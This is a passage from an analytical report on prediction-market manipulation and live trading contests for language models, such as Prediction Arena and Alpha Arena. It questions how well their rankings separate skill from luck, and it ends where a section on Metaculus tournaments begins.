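According to a well-known argument, manipulation can even improve a market, because a manipulator who buys at a bad price gives better-informed traders a chance to profit. Suppose the true chance of an event is 60% and a manipulator pushes the price to 65 cents. An informed trader can then buy No for 35 cents when it is worth 40, an expected profit of 14%. The prospect of such profits gives people a reason to study the question, and in a model by Hanson and Oprea (2009), their extra effort can make prices more accurate than they would have been without the manipulator.

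The argument depends on several conditions. Someone has to know that the price is wrong, or be able to find out for less than the likely profit. In a market with $8,000 of total trading, a day's research may cost more than anyone could win. The distortion also has to exceed the cost of trading. With a six-cent spread, the informed trader would pay 38 cents for the No contract and expect to gain only two cents. Informed traders also need spare money, which they may have to leave in the market for months. The Manifold results suggest that small markets often fail to meet these conditions.

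The argument also requires that the manipulator cannot affect what the contract pays. An informed trader who bets against a false price makes money only if the contract settles according to the facts.

### Faking volume

Some traders buy and sell among accounts they control to make a market look busy, a practice known as wash trading. This may make an exchange look more successful, and a contract's price may seem to reflect the opinions of more traders than it does.

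Researchers can look for signs of wash trading in Polymarket's public records. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe measured how concentrated each account's trading was by squaring the share of its volume that went to each partner and adding up the squares. An account with one partner scores 1, and an account that trades equally with two scores 0.5. To limit the influence of possible wash trading, they excluded purchases by accounts that scored 0.5 or more. These made up 17.7% of accounts but only 3.9% of the dollars spent.

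This rough filter can err in both directions. Someone who has made a single honest bet against one other person scores 1, so the 17.7% probably includes many casual users. But ten accounts under one owner could trade evenly among themselves and each score only 0.11, well below the threshold. The true amount of fake trading could therefore be higher or lower than 3.9%.

### Changing the outcome

A trader can also manipulate the event itself, or the measurement that settles the bet. Dai and colleagues, at Stanford and Singapore Management University, found strong signs of this in Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contracts. Each contract paid $1 if bitcoin ended the five minutes at or above its starting price. Settlement used a price combined from many exchanges, read once at the closing moment.

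A holder of the contract could therefore profit by buying or selling bitcoin itself just before the close. If bitcoin was slightly below its starting price, a large purchase in the last few seconds could push it above that price, and the contract would pay in full even if bitcoin fell back immediately.

Dai and colleagues compared trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, before and after the contract launched in February 2026. After the launch, net buying or selling in the last ten seconds of each five-minute period rose by about 50% relative to the rest of the period. The rise was almost four times as large when the contract was still close to even odds, which is when pushing the price is most likely to change the result. In those cases, about a quarter of the final price move reversed within ten seconds, which would not be expected if real news had caused the move.

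They then examined the 1,613 periods with the most lopsided late trading, a tenth of the total. A side that the market gave at least a 90% chance ten seconds before the close normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when the lopsided late trading went against it. They label 821 accounts as manipulators. These accounts together made $8.2 million in those periods and roughly broke even in the others, and ordinary traders bore most of the losses.

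Parts of this evidence are weaker than they look. Any large late trade can tip a close contest, whatever the motive, so the 34% doesn't prove intent. The researchers also chose the 821 accounts partly because they had made money in the suspect periods, so the group was bound to show a profit there. However, it is unlikely that these were professional traders innocently offsetting the risk of contracts they had sold, because they would have built up such positions gradually and would have had almost nothing to offset when the result was nearly certain.

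The strongest evidence comes from differences in the contracts' rules. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract settled in the same way, but a last-second push is less likely to matter over a longer period. Its launch raised late trading by only about 7%, with no detectable reversal afterwards. In August 2026, a few weeks after the study first appeared, Polymarket began to settle on an average price. Since 14 August that average has covered the last 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds moves the settlement price by only a sixth as much as before.

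After the change to an averaging rule, late trading against a strong favourite no longer affected the result. The favourite lost 2.5% of the time in such cases, compared with 2.0% in normal periods. In the 79 days before the change, 921 accounts met Dai and colleagues' definition of a manipulator and made $7.4 million in the suspect periods. In the 79 days from 14 August, the same accounts made $8,000 in such periods. An averaging rule is unlikely to have eliminated profits from honest skill at predicting bitcoin, so the drop suggests that the earlier profits came from manipulation.

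Tampering with a physical instrument can be cheaper still. In April 2026, Polymarket settled bets on the daily high temperature in Paris using a sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport. DL News reported that the sensor recorded sharp evening spikes on 6 and 15 April. On 15 April, one trader made $21,398 in profit on a $119 bet, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). An analytics firm found that no other station in the area had recorded that day's spike, and that the bet was 20 times the trader's usual size.

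France's weather service inspected the station and filed a tampering complaint with the airport police, as Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports. The police were still investigating in late April, so the case against any particular bettor was unproven. Polymarket has since switched to a sensor at another Paris airport, but it still relies on a single instrument.

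Other contracts carry similar risks. Kalshi banned and fined several political candidates in April 2026 for betting on themselves, according to NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026). A candidate could bet on losing and then lose on purpose, which is much easier than winning. AI contracts are exposed too, because company insiders know release dates in advance and people can rig the public leaderboards that settle some bets.

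### What manipulation does to a model's score

A distorted price makes the market easier to beat. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening and a model forecasts 60%. If someone has pushed the price from 60 cents to 65, the model now beats the market by an average of about 0.005 per question on the logarithmic score, though its forecast is no better than before. A developer could arrange this by using one account to push prices up and letting the model bet against them from another, then reporting only the model's profit and not the matching loss in the first account. Testers can make this harder by keeping the choice of questions secret and comparing the model with an average of prices at several randomly chosen moments.

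Wash trades can inflate a market's volume without changing its price or outcome, so they may not affect the score on any one question. But if a tester includes only markets with more than $50,000 of trading, or gives busier markets more weight, wash trades could cause a market with little real trading to be included or weighted too heavily. The cost of moving the price by five points at the time of the forecast is a better measure of how much money backs that price.

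A manipulated outcome penalises good forecasters, most of all those who were rightly confident. The winning Paris bet paid about 180 times its stake, which implies a price of roughly half a cent. A model that put the chance of such a temperature at 0.1%, a reasonable figure for a working sensor, would have bet on No. If it followed the Kelly rule, it would have staked and lost 82% of its money. If it instead staked the same amount on every contract, the loss would have cancelled the winnings from about 180 similar bets. Manipulation of weather markets is a particular concern because the models in Prediction Arena traded heavily in them.

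Averaging over many questions does not remove this error, because manipulators choose the contracts where a small manipulation earns the most. A tester can leave out contracts that depend on one instrument or on a price at a single instant, and check surprising results against a second source before counting them. The exchange pays out on the official reading, so the model's account will still show the loss, but the tester can keep it out of the model's forecasting score.

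## Prediction Arena: six models betting real money on Kalshi and Polymarket

Prediction Arena gave six language models $10,000 each and let them trade on Kalshi for 57 days, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. All six lost money. The losses are real evidence about these systems, but the ranking of the models is much weaker evidence than the paper suggests.

### How the trial worked

The models were Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Pro from Google DeepMind, GLM-4.7 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and two from xAI, Grok 4.1 Fast and a test version of Grok 4.20. They all had the same instructions and web search tool, and no human could overrule a trade. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received the current prices, its open positions and a summary of its past mistakes, and decided what to do.

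The instructions described two ways to make money. A model could estimate the probability of an event, buy contracts that looked cheap and hold them until they settled. Or it could bet on a price movement and sell before settlement, which the models did with 51% to 83% of their positions.

The researchers chose 29 series of Kalshi contracts for the models to trade. Seven covered finance, five weather, five politics and four cryptocurrency, and the rest covered sport, entertainment and AI. No model could put more than 15% of its account into one market. The researchers valued open positions at the bid, the price a model would get by selling at once. A model that paid 50 cents for a contract it could sell for 48 therefore showed an immediate 4% loss.

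From 9 February, the models also traded real money on Polymarket, where they had to find their own markets among everything on the exchange.

### The results

The paper reports each Kalshi account's return up to 14 February and over the whole trial. The third column gives the return for the last 23 days, calculated by dividing the account's final value by its value on 14 February.

| Model | Kalshi, to 14 February | Kalshi, after 14 February | Kalshi, whole trial | Polymarket, from 9 February |
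|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −7.2% | −9.5% | −16.0% | −0.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | −4.4% | −16.3% | −20.0% | −1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | −11.9% | −9.8% | −20.5% | −0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −7.2% | −20.2% | −25.9% | −2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3% | −7.0% | −30.5% | −1.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −26.8% | −5.4% | −30.8% | 0% (no trades) |

Every Kalshi account lost money in both periods. The six models traded many of the same markets, so the twelve results are not independent, but bad luck is unlikely to explain them all. As set up, these systems could not beat Kalshi's prices after costs.

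These losses don't show that the models forecast badly. The models could accept other people's offers but not post their own, a disadvantage that Bürgi and colleagues measured on Kalshi. Frequent selling added to the cost, since a model that buys and then sells early pays the spread, which the paper puts at two to five cents in typical cases. Even an agent with no view would therefore be expected to lose money, so it makes more sense to compare the models' returns with that agent's than with zero. Prediction Arena compared language models only with each other, whereas *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), a benchmark of AI stock traders, recommends comparing every agent with simple trading rules.

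The paper also didn't score the models' probabilities against the market's prices, and it lists a calibration analysis as future work. Each model had instructions to calculate a probability before betting on an outcome, so the logs may already contain most of the data needed for this analysis.

### Mostly a weather test

Contracts on daily temperatures open and settle quickly, so weather made up 71% to 97% of each model's settled positions in the Kalshi trial. The paper says that the trial "functioned largely as a weather-forecasting benchmark".

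The six models settled 700 positions, so at most about 200 concerned anything else. Results on other subjects come from tiny samples. Gemini's 67% win rate on political bets is based on only three bets. GLM-4.7 lost all seven of its settled financial bets, losing $421 in total. Only Claude had meaningful activity in six of the seven subject areas. The 2024 proposal for testing models on prediction markets was based on the assumption that a profitable trader would need broad knowledge, and this trial hardly tested that assumption.

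Even the weather bets are weaker evidence than they appear, because several bets could depend on the same temperature reading. The three temperature series on the list were the daily highs in New York and Miami and the daily low in Denver. Over 57 days, they produced at most 171 readings for all six models to bet on, and a model could hold several contracts on the same reading. A forecaster with a large edge may need hundreds of independent bets to demonstrate it. Someone could also tamper with the instruments that take the readings, as may have happened in Paris.

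The models had only a basic web search, so a low score may reflect what a model could look up as much as how well it reasoned. The researchers plan to add specialised data sources.

### Skill or luck

The paper attributes the spread in returns to systematic differences in accuracy, risk discipline and, in the later period, whether a model kept trading. It explicitly rules out market luck. If lasting differences in skill drove the results, the models that did best up to 14 February should also have tended to do best afterwards.

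The ranking almost reversed in the second period, after 14 February. Gemini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the two worst performers in the first period, lost the least in the second, while Grok 4.20 and Claude fell from the top half to the bottom two places. The correlation between the two rankings is about −0.8. If the rankings were unrelated, a correlation that strong in either direction would occur about 7% of the time, so the reversal may be chance. But the results don't support the idea that the first period had identified the better traders. The final table doesn't show the reversal because it includes the early losses, which left Gemini and Grok 4.1 Fast in last place overall.

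Those two may have lost little because they had nearly stopped trading. The paper gives 664 trades when describing Gemini's decline up to 14 February, and the same number as Gemini's total for the whole trial. The researchers say they recorded each account after every trading cycle, but they have only 5,444 records, about 900 per model. One cycle every 45 minutes for 57 days would have produced 1,824 per model, so some accounts were apparently idle for long stretches. Leaving out Gemini and Grok 4.1 Fast removes most of the reversal, but the remaining four show no sign of persistent skill. GPT-5.2 did worst of the four in the first period and almost matched the best in the second.

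The paper also argues that the models' ranking by win rate on settled bets was stable. However, the first-period win rates it quotes for Grok 4.20, Gemini and Grok 4.1 Fast are identical to their full-trial win rates (51.9%, 28.8% and 15.4%). Either almost none of these models' bets settled after 14 February, or the paper used the same figures for both periods. In both cases, the figures don't provide a second test of the ranking.

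Each model had only one account, so we don't know how much results would vary between two copies of the same model. The closest thing to a repeat was an earlier run of Grok 4.20 under a code name, which made 10.9% in 23 days. The same model lost 20% in the main trial. That difference of 31 percentage points is about twice the gap between the best and worst models in the main trial. The two runs took place in different weeks, so luck is not the only possible explanation.

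Other trading records suggest that such gaps are normal. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis et al., 2026) studied two large groups of AI agents trading cryptocurrency. Two identical sets of instructions produced results about $3,500 apart. In one case, shifting an otherwise identical agent's schedule by 15 minutes turned a $21 gain into an $88 loss. Those agents traded with borrowed money in volatile markets, so the dollar amounts do not carry over to Kalshi. But in the stock-trading benchmark, even a single year-long run could not separate most models, and Prediction Arena ran for eight weeks.

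### Why the Polymarket losses were so small

The six models lost an average of 1.1% on Polymarket, a figure that includes Grok 4.1 Fast, which never traded. The paper contrasts this with an average loss of 22.6% on Kalshi over the same period, February 9 to March 9, and concludes that a platform's design has a profound effect on which models succeed.

The 22.6% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's own table. The average Kalshi loss over the entire trial was about 24%. The six accounts together fell 12% between 14 February and the end, from about $51,700 to $45,600. For the 22.6% to be right, they would have to have been almost level with their starting value on 9 February and then lost about 12% in the next five days. But Gemini's account had been falling since 13 January, and Grok 4.1 Fast's had already had two of the three largest drops in the trial. The figure is probably a return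 since January, in which case the true gap between the exchanges is about half what the paper reports.

A gap of ten points or so would still need explaining. The paper suggests that the models may have chosen better markets on Polymarket, or that prices there were more favourable. They may also have bet less. Returns are a percentage of the whole account, including idle cash, so a model that loses 20% of everything it stakes will lose 20% of its account if it stakes all of it once, and 1% if it stakes a twentieth. Together, the models made 481 trades in four weeks on Polymarket, or about 17 a day, compared with about 51 a day on Kalshi. These counts don't show how much the models staked, so a fair comparison would use profit per dollar staked.

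A high win rate also doesn't mean that a model made money. Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled Polymarket bets, the highest rate on either exchange, but lost 1.9% of its account. GLM-4.7 won 10.5% and almost broke even. Someone who pays 75 cents per contract and wins 71.4% of the time loses an average of 3.6 cents on each, while someone who pays 5 cents can profit from winning one bet in ten. Win rates should therefore be compared with the average price paid, not with the 50% that the paper treats as the result of random guessing. Grok's rate also comes from only 18 trades and could reflect as few as five wins in seven settled bets.

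### "Cannot be gamed or overfitted"

The claim is correct about the answers, which did not exist yet when the models placed their bets.

It is wrong about the harness, because the researchers repeatedly revised the shared instructions after seeing failures. They changed how the prompt presented each model's portfolio and past losing patterns, and its advice on how much to stake. These changes were sensible, but they also fitted the system to this set of markets. A shared prompt may also suit one model better than another, and the paper acknowledges that it may not bring out each model's full ability.

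Anyone quoting the results can also choose which run and date to quote. Grok 4.20 made 10.9% in its earlier run. On 6 February, 25 days into the main trial, its account was 15.5% above its starting value. Five days later it fell 9% in a single session, when several related bets lost together. The 15% cap could not prevent this because it applied to each market separately. The account ended the trial down 20%.

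On 4 March, The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Grok 4.20 model tops prediction leaderboards with 35% returns* (2026) reported that the model had also "dominated" Prediction Arena. The 35% return came from a different contest, Alpha Arena. In Prediction Arena, Grok 4.20 had led on 14 February, but with a loss of 4.4%. The trial ended five days after the article appeared, with the model's account down 20%.

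### Live trading and paper trading

Four newer models joined on 6 March, but only for three days of paper trading, meaning simulated trades at live prices with no real money or counterparty. On Kalshi, GPT-5.4 gained 1.2% from five trades, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.1%, GLM-5 lost 4.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not trade. On Polymarket, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.1%. The paper's abstract highlights Gemini's gain as the best return of any model, but the paper warns elsewhere that market movements alone could produce a 5% difference in that time.

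Paper trading is easier than live trading partly because every order goes through. Suppose a model wants 1,000 contracts at 40 cents and correctly believes they are worth 43, but only 200 are on offer at that price. The paper account buys all 1,000 and expects a profit of $30. The live account gets 200, for an expected profit of $6, and must pay more for the rest or go without. The exchanges often rejected the live models' orders because nobody would trade at the price the models had set. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) notes that results on such exchanges depend on spreads, fees and an order's place in the queue, all of which a simulation has to model or ignore.

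The simulation that Barton and colleagues used for most of their second group of agents filled every order at the current price, left out the regular payments that holders of such contracts make to each other, and closed failing positions about twice as late as the real exchange would have. Those agents lost money anyway, and they would probably have lost more on the real exchange. A paper profit is less informative than a paper loss, because it may depend on trades that nobody would have accepted. Paper trading is still useful for cheaply running many copies of a model, which Prediction Arena lacked.

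### Newer models against the same exchanges

The researchers planned to run the newer models for at least 30 days. Another study suggests that the losses of early 2026 are a poor guide to what later models can do. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) compared 94,453 forecasts by 18 models with the Kalshi and Polymarket prices at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all had better Brier scores than the market, by statistically significant margins. Two versions of GPT-5.5 with different prompts scored worse than the market, one of them significantly so. One of the paper's five authors works for Kalshi's research arm.

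Gu and colleagues then simulated several ways of betting on these forecasts. Their preferred method stakes more when the forecast differs more from the price. In a simple yes-or-no market without costs, a trader whose forecast is p buys 2(p − q) contracts at price q, where a negative number means selling. If the true probability is p*, the expected profit is

2(p − q)(p* − q) = [(p* − q)² − (p* − p)²] + (p − q)²

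The bracket is the forecaster's advantage over the market in expected Brier score. The last term is the squared disagreement between them, which is never negative. A forecaster more accurate than the market therefore always has a positive expected profit, and a slightly less accurate one can still make money if it disagrees with the market enough. In the simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned a 38.9% return on the money staked. One of the GPT-5.5 versions earned 16.8% despite its worse Brier score. With Kelly stakes on the same forecasts, both would have lost everything, which the paper attributes to the Kelly rule's sensitivity to badly calibrated probabilities.

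Prediction Arena's models chose their own stakes, so part of their losses may have come from badly sized bets on reasonable forecasts. Gu and colleagues' simulation used real buying and selling prices but assumed the bets would not move them, which favours the models. They therefore also ran an agent on Kalshi with real money for a month, and it made a profit after spreads and fees. They present this as a preliminary test of whether the method can work in practice. The test was only slightly longer than the run in which Grok 4.20 made 10.9%.

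## Alpha Arena: live trading and the comparison with chance

Prediction Arena compared its models only with each other, so its results don't show how a trader with no skill would have done. A blogger compared results with chance for Alpha Arena, an earlier contest in which language models traded cryptocurrency with real money. At one point two of the six models had doubled their money, but luck alone could easily have produced a leader with that return.

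### The first season

In October 2025, the American AI lab Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each and let them trade for 17 days without human help. The models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and two Chinese models, DeepSeek v3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. They traded perpetual futures on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange whose trades anyone can check. A perpetual future is a contract with no expiry date that lets a trader bet on a coin's price rising (going long) or falling (going short) without owning the coin. Leverage means taking a position larger than the money put down, so at ten times leverage a 1% price move changes the trader's stake by 10%.

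According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, all the models received the same instructions and market data every two to three minutes. The data consisted only of numbers, such as prices, trading volumes and technical indicators for six coins. Each model also received the state of its own account, but had no news, web search or record of its earlier decisions. Each reply specified a coin, a direction, a size, a level of leverage, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the prices at which to take a profit or cut a loss.

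The bets were large relative to the accounts. In one trade, Claude had about $10,300 in its account and bought contracts on 0.62 bitcoin, worth about $67,000. Bitcoin rose 2.6% in the next 16 hours, and the position gained $1,756, or 17% of the account.

### Leaders for a week

The table shows the standings at three points. The first column comes from Protos' *DeepSeek outperforms Grok, Claude in AI crypto trading contest*, and the last from the founder's closing figures, reported in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

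| Model | After three days | 27 October | Final, 3 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | Not reported | $20,850 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $14,200 | $22,900 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $12,490 | Briefly above $10,000 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $6,700 | Just over $4,000 | $5,445 |
| Grok 4 | $13,800 | Briefly above $10,000 | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $7,200 | Just over $4,000 | $4,126 |

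Cryptonewz's *China's DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen AI Beat Rivals in Crypto Trading Contest* reported the 27 October balances, with a week of trading left. Despite its headline, the article describes the two models only as leading a contest still in progress. By the end, DeepSeek had lost more than half of its 27 October balance and Qwen about two-fifths. DeepSeek still led on 31 October, with $14,764 to Qwen's $13,121 according to Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*, but it lost the lead in the last three days. Grok was second three days into the contest and finished fifth.

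The balances were accurate when the outlets reported them, but writers overclaimed when they treated them as evidence of which models, or which country's models, trade best. Bitcoin Magazine claimed in the headline of *Alpha Arena Reveals AI Trading Flaws* that Western models had lost 80% of their capital in a week. The largest loss at the end of the contest was about 60%.

Even the final ranking depends on the source. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* gives the same results as the founder for Qwen and DeepSeek but different losses for the other four, and it ranks Grok above Gemini. Polymarket had a contract on which model would lose the most. Grok finished $82 above last place by the founder's figures and more than $1,700 above it by Protos'.

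### What random trading would have earned

Around the late-October peak, Magnus Ross began writing the blog post *Zero alpha* (2025) to test whether the leaders had shown any skill. Ross wrote a program that traded the same coins at random, with leverage and trading frequency similar to the models', and ran it many times. The results formed a null distribution, the range of results expected from traders with no skill. About 10% of the random runs did as well as the best model, so its result did not meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

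Leverage makes a doubling unremarkable. Suppose a trader holds positions worth seven times the account, about the level Claude had reached on 20 October, and coin prices move up or down at random by 3% on a typical day. Over ten days, the standard deviation of the price change is 3% × √10, or about 9.5%, which sevenfold leverage turns into 66% of the account. A gain of 100% is then 1.5 standard deviations above zero, and a gain at least that large happens by luck about 7% of the time. Without leverage, a 100% gain would be more than ten standard deviations above zero.

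The 10% also understates the role of luck. It is the chance that one random trader matches the leader, but the leader was the best of six. If six independent random traders each have a 10% chance, at least one succeeds 47% of the time (1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47). At least two succeed about 11% of the time, so it isn't very surprising that Qwen also doubled its money. The models all traded the same six coins, so their results were not independent, and the 47% is probably a little too high and the 11% too low.

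By the end of the season, the leaders had lost most of their gains, and Ross found that no model had done better than random trading. The models may still have had some skill, since such a short and volatile contest could hardly have detected it. Under the same assumptions as before, even a trader with a true average return of 10% every 17 days would need about 590 such seasons for an 80% chance of a statistically significant profit.

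A trading score needs to be compared with chance because, as on Kalshi, costs alone would give an unskilled trader an expected loss. Qwen paid $1,654 in fees, about 17% of its starting capital, and Gemini paid $1,331. A rising market helps everyone who holds long positions, and leverage widens the range of results that luck can produce, so a 22% return could be extraordinary in one contest and ordinary in another. More entrants also make it more likely that at least one will profit by luck. A Bloomberg article reprinted by ThinkAdvisor reports that the blog Flat Circle tracked 11 AI trading contests, and that every one had at least one profitable model, though the median model made money in only two. If eight models each have an independent 30% chance of finishing ahead by luck, at least one will do so in 94% of contests.

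The random trader also has to resemble the model. Gemini made 238 trades and Claude 38, so a single random strategy can't closely match both. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* builds a separate comparison for each of its 91 runs. It keeps the date and direction of every trade and replaces the stock with a random one from the same sector, repeating this 1,000 times. On average, the models' trades ranked at the 54th percentile of these random versions, compared with the 50th expected if they had no skill at choosing stocks. Seven runs ranked above the 95th percentile, where luck alone would put four or five, but six ranked below the 5th. Because the dates stay fixed, this comparison tests only the choice of stock and gives a model no credit for buying before the whole market rises. Ross's random trader traded at random times, so it tests timing as well but can't show which part of a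 model's trading failed.

### Whether the winners won again

A second test of skill is whether the same models do well in the next contest. Before the first season, Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, held a smaller trial with $100 at stake. Grok won and DeepSeek lost, which was an early hint that the same models might not do well each time.

Nof1 ran its next contest, Season 1.5, from 20 November to 3 December 2025. Eight models traded tokens that track American technology stocks and the Nasdaq index. Each model had four $10,000 accounts, one for each of four sets of rules. ForkLog described the first set as a baseline with news and memory. The second emphasised preserving capital, the third let models see their rivals' results, and the fourth required high leverage. Only 6 of the 32 accounts made a profit, and all 32 together lost about a third of their money.

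The winner was Grok 4.20, the test version that lost 20% on Kalshi a few weeks later. Aigazine gives its four returns as 34.59%, 3.66%, 1.93% and 0.48%, so one account earned 85% of Grok's profit. Two of the six profitable accounts belonged to other models, and both apparently did better than three of Grok's four. Finviz's *Elon Musk's Grok 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models In Live Stock Trading* relayed a claim that Grok was the only model to finish in profit, which may be true if each model's accounts are combined.

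In April 2026, the University of Hong Kong's business school began a similar trial with ten models, which traded currencies, precious metals and a stock index at live prices. Each model started with $100,000, though the school's release, *Testing AI in the Real World*, does not state whether the money was real. After six weeks, Qwen had gained 9.9% and DeepSeek had lost 15.1%. The release names Qwen as the winner in one place but elsewhere credits Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with the strongest return.

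The next table shows how four developers' models performed in the three contests. The Season 1.5 figures are rough because they come from balances that Aigazine published shortly after trading closed.

| Model family | Season 1: cryptocurrency | Season 1.5: technology stocks | Hong Kong: mainly currencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +22%, first of six | About −40% | +9.9%, first or second of ten |
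| DeepSeek | +5%, second | About −41% | −15.1%, last |
| GPT | −59%, last | About −11% | Near break-even |
| Kimi | Did not enter | About −36% | Among the top three |

Rankings did not carry over from one contest to the next. Most developers had released new versions between contests, so a change in rank could reflect a change in the model. But Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek v3.1, which entered both of Nof1's seasons, were the only models to make money in the first and lost about two-fifths of it in the second. Qwen returned to the top in Hong Kong with a newer model, but one success after one failure does not show consistency. Prediction Arena's ranking was just as unstable, and Nof1 reported that rankings had varied from run to run in its own tests.

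HKU Business School also found that the trading results did not fully match its earlier rankings of models for reasoning, and concluded that traditional benchmarks are no longer sufficient. The mismatch is weak support for that conclusion because a ranking produced mostly by luck would also fail to match the reasoning scores, and the trial ran for six weeks with only one account per model.

### Are the findings about behaviour firmer?

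Nof1 would accept much of this criticism. During the first season, it wrote that early successes might be luck, that the sample was small and the period short, and that it did not intend to name a permanent best trader from a single run. It said it aimed to observe how models behave, including how much risk they take, how often they trade and whether they follow their own plans.

Alpha Arena produced far more data on the models' behaviour than on their profits. Qwen won the first season with 43 trades, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese review of both seasons. Only 25% to 30% of each model's trades made money, so Qwen won with about a dozen profitable trades. Over the season's 17 days, each model made roughly 10,000 decisions about whether to buy, sell or hold. These decisions were far from independent, since Claude kept its bitcoin position through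 443 in a row, but they are still better evidence of a model's habits than the final balance is of its skill.

The best-supported finding is that small changes to a prompt can alter what a model does. Nof1's early prompts listed prices from newest to oldest. Several models read them in the opposite order, even though the prompt stated the order, and so mistook rises for falls. Reversing the list fixed the error. Using "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing also made the models inconsistent until Nof1 clarified the terms. In each case, one thing changed and the effect was visible without waiting for the market. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* reports a more careful test. In all six paired runs, GPT-5.6 Luna held a smaller share of its account in stocks when given a rule to hold 30% cash in uncertain or risky markets. The average reduction was 30 percentage points.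 None of the study's 91 runs showed a statistically significant profit from choosing stocks well.

Nof1's claim that each model has its own trading style is less secure. It reported that Claude rarely bet on falling prices, while Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini did so often, and that Qwen took the largest positions. It did not give error ranges for these patterns or say how many test runs they were based on. Some of them reappeared in Season 1.5, where Azhang said that Claude mostly bet on rising prices, Gemini would bet on falling ones and Qwen readily used high leverage. Trading frequency was much less stable. Qwen made 43 trades in the first season but 1,418 in one of the four contests of Season 1.5, where Grok 4.20 made 158 under the same prompt. The markets and the instructions had both changed between seasons, so Qwen's trading frequency evidently depended on the whole set-up and not only on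 the model.

The harness may explain part of Qwen's first victory. In early tests, the models traded so often that fees consumed their small gains, so Nof1 rewrote the prompt to encourage fewer and larger positions, introduced leverage, and tied the size of each position to the model's stated confidence. Qwen routinely reported the highest confidence of the six models, but Nof1 found no apparent connection between confidence and results. Under these rules, a model that overstates its confidence would take bigger bets, making it more likely to finish at either the top or the bottom.

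Nof1 benefits when general-purpose models fail in its contest, whereas a developer testing its own model usually wants it to succeed. Nof1 raised $15 million in May 2026 and plans to sell a platform for AI trading agents. One investor, SUI Group, presented the models' losses as support for Nof1's thesis that general-purpose models need specialised training and infrastructure to trade well. Azhang has also said that Nof1 deliberately made the first season hard by giving the models only numerical data, which they handle poorly.

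Season 2, which will test Nof1's own models, had not started by late November 2026. Sina reports that the lab plans longer trials and comparisons with simple strategies, such as buying and holding the assets. Those comparisons will matter more once Nof1 is judging its own models.

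## Forecasting tests without bets: Metaculus, play money and replayed markets

Each model's results in the trading contests depended on its forecasts, but also on how much it staked, the fees it paid and a great deal of luck. A forecasting tournament leaves out the trading. Entrants state probabilities, which are graded with a scoring rule after the events have happened. Leaving out the bets loses little if markets are accurate because well-informed people compete in them, but it may lose a lot if they are accurate because of the money.

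### Real money against play money

In *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?*, Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004) compared real-money and play-money markets using prices for 208 professional American football games over fourteen weeks of the 2003 season. On TradeSports, people bet their own dollars, and trading averaged $7,530 per contract. NewsFutures gave new members a little play money and topped up anyone who ran low. Each month, the players with the most play money could bid it on a few real prizes worth hundreds of dollars.

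TradeSports, which used real money, and NewsFutures, which used play money, predicted games about equally well. Favourites on TradeSports had an average predicted chance of 65.1% and won 65.9% of their games. On NewsFutures the figures were 65.6% and 66.8%. The average gap between price and outcome was 0.439 with real money and 0.436 with play money. When the researchers entered both sets of prices in a forecasting contest against 1,947 people, the play-money prices ranked 11th after fourteen weeks and the real-money prices 12th.

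The paper reports a standard error of 0.016 for the difference of 0.003, but that figure assumes the two sets of prices were unrelated. Both sets covered the same games and differed by only 3.4 points on average, so a game-by-game comparison would have a standard error of about 0.003. Any advantage of real money for these games was therefore well under one percentage point.

The prices may have been so close because football is an unusual subject. Newspapers scrutinise every team, and NewsFutures members could look up the odds in large real-money betting markets. The experiment can't show how accurate play-money prices would be on a question nobody was betting real money on. A later statistical comparison found real-money markets significantly more accurate for events outside sport.

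Using real money instead of play money could make a market's forecasts more or less accurate. It rewards traders for doing research, but it also gives more influence to those who happen to be rich. In a play-money market, traders become rich mainly by making correct forecasts.

In an opinion piece carried by Jewish World Review in July 2026, Servan-Schreiber said the experiment had disproved the idea that prediction markets need real money to work. The 2004 paper's conclusion was more cautious and tied to a sport that people already follow closely and bet on heavily.

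Hypermind, a play-money exchange where 70% of the markets concern elections and geopolitics, provides better evidence on other subjects. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, analysed 1,141 of its markets over twelve years. Their average Brier score was 0.119, compared with 0.155 for Polymarket and 0.151 for Kalshi after an adjustment for subject matter. But the three exchanges rarely listed the same question, and their markets ran in different years and for different lengths of time. Hypermind also published the report itself. The report supports rough parity, which is all Servan-Schreiber claims from the Brier scores.

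Members of both play-money exchanges had something at stake, because they competed for standing and small prizes. They did not have to risk their savings, and an AI model has no savings to risk.

### Metaculus's tournaments

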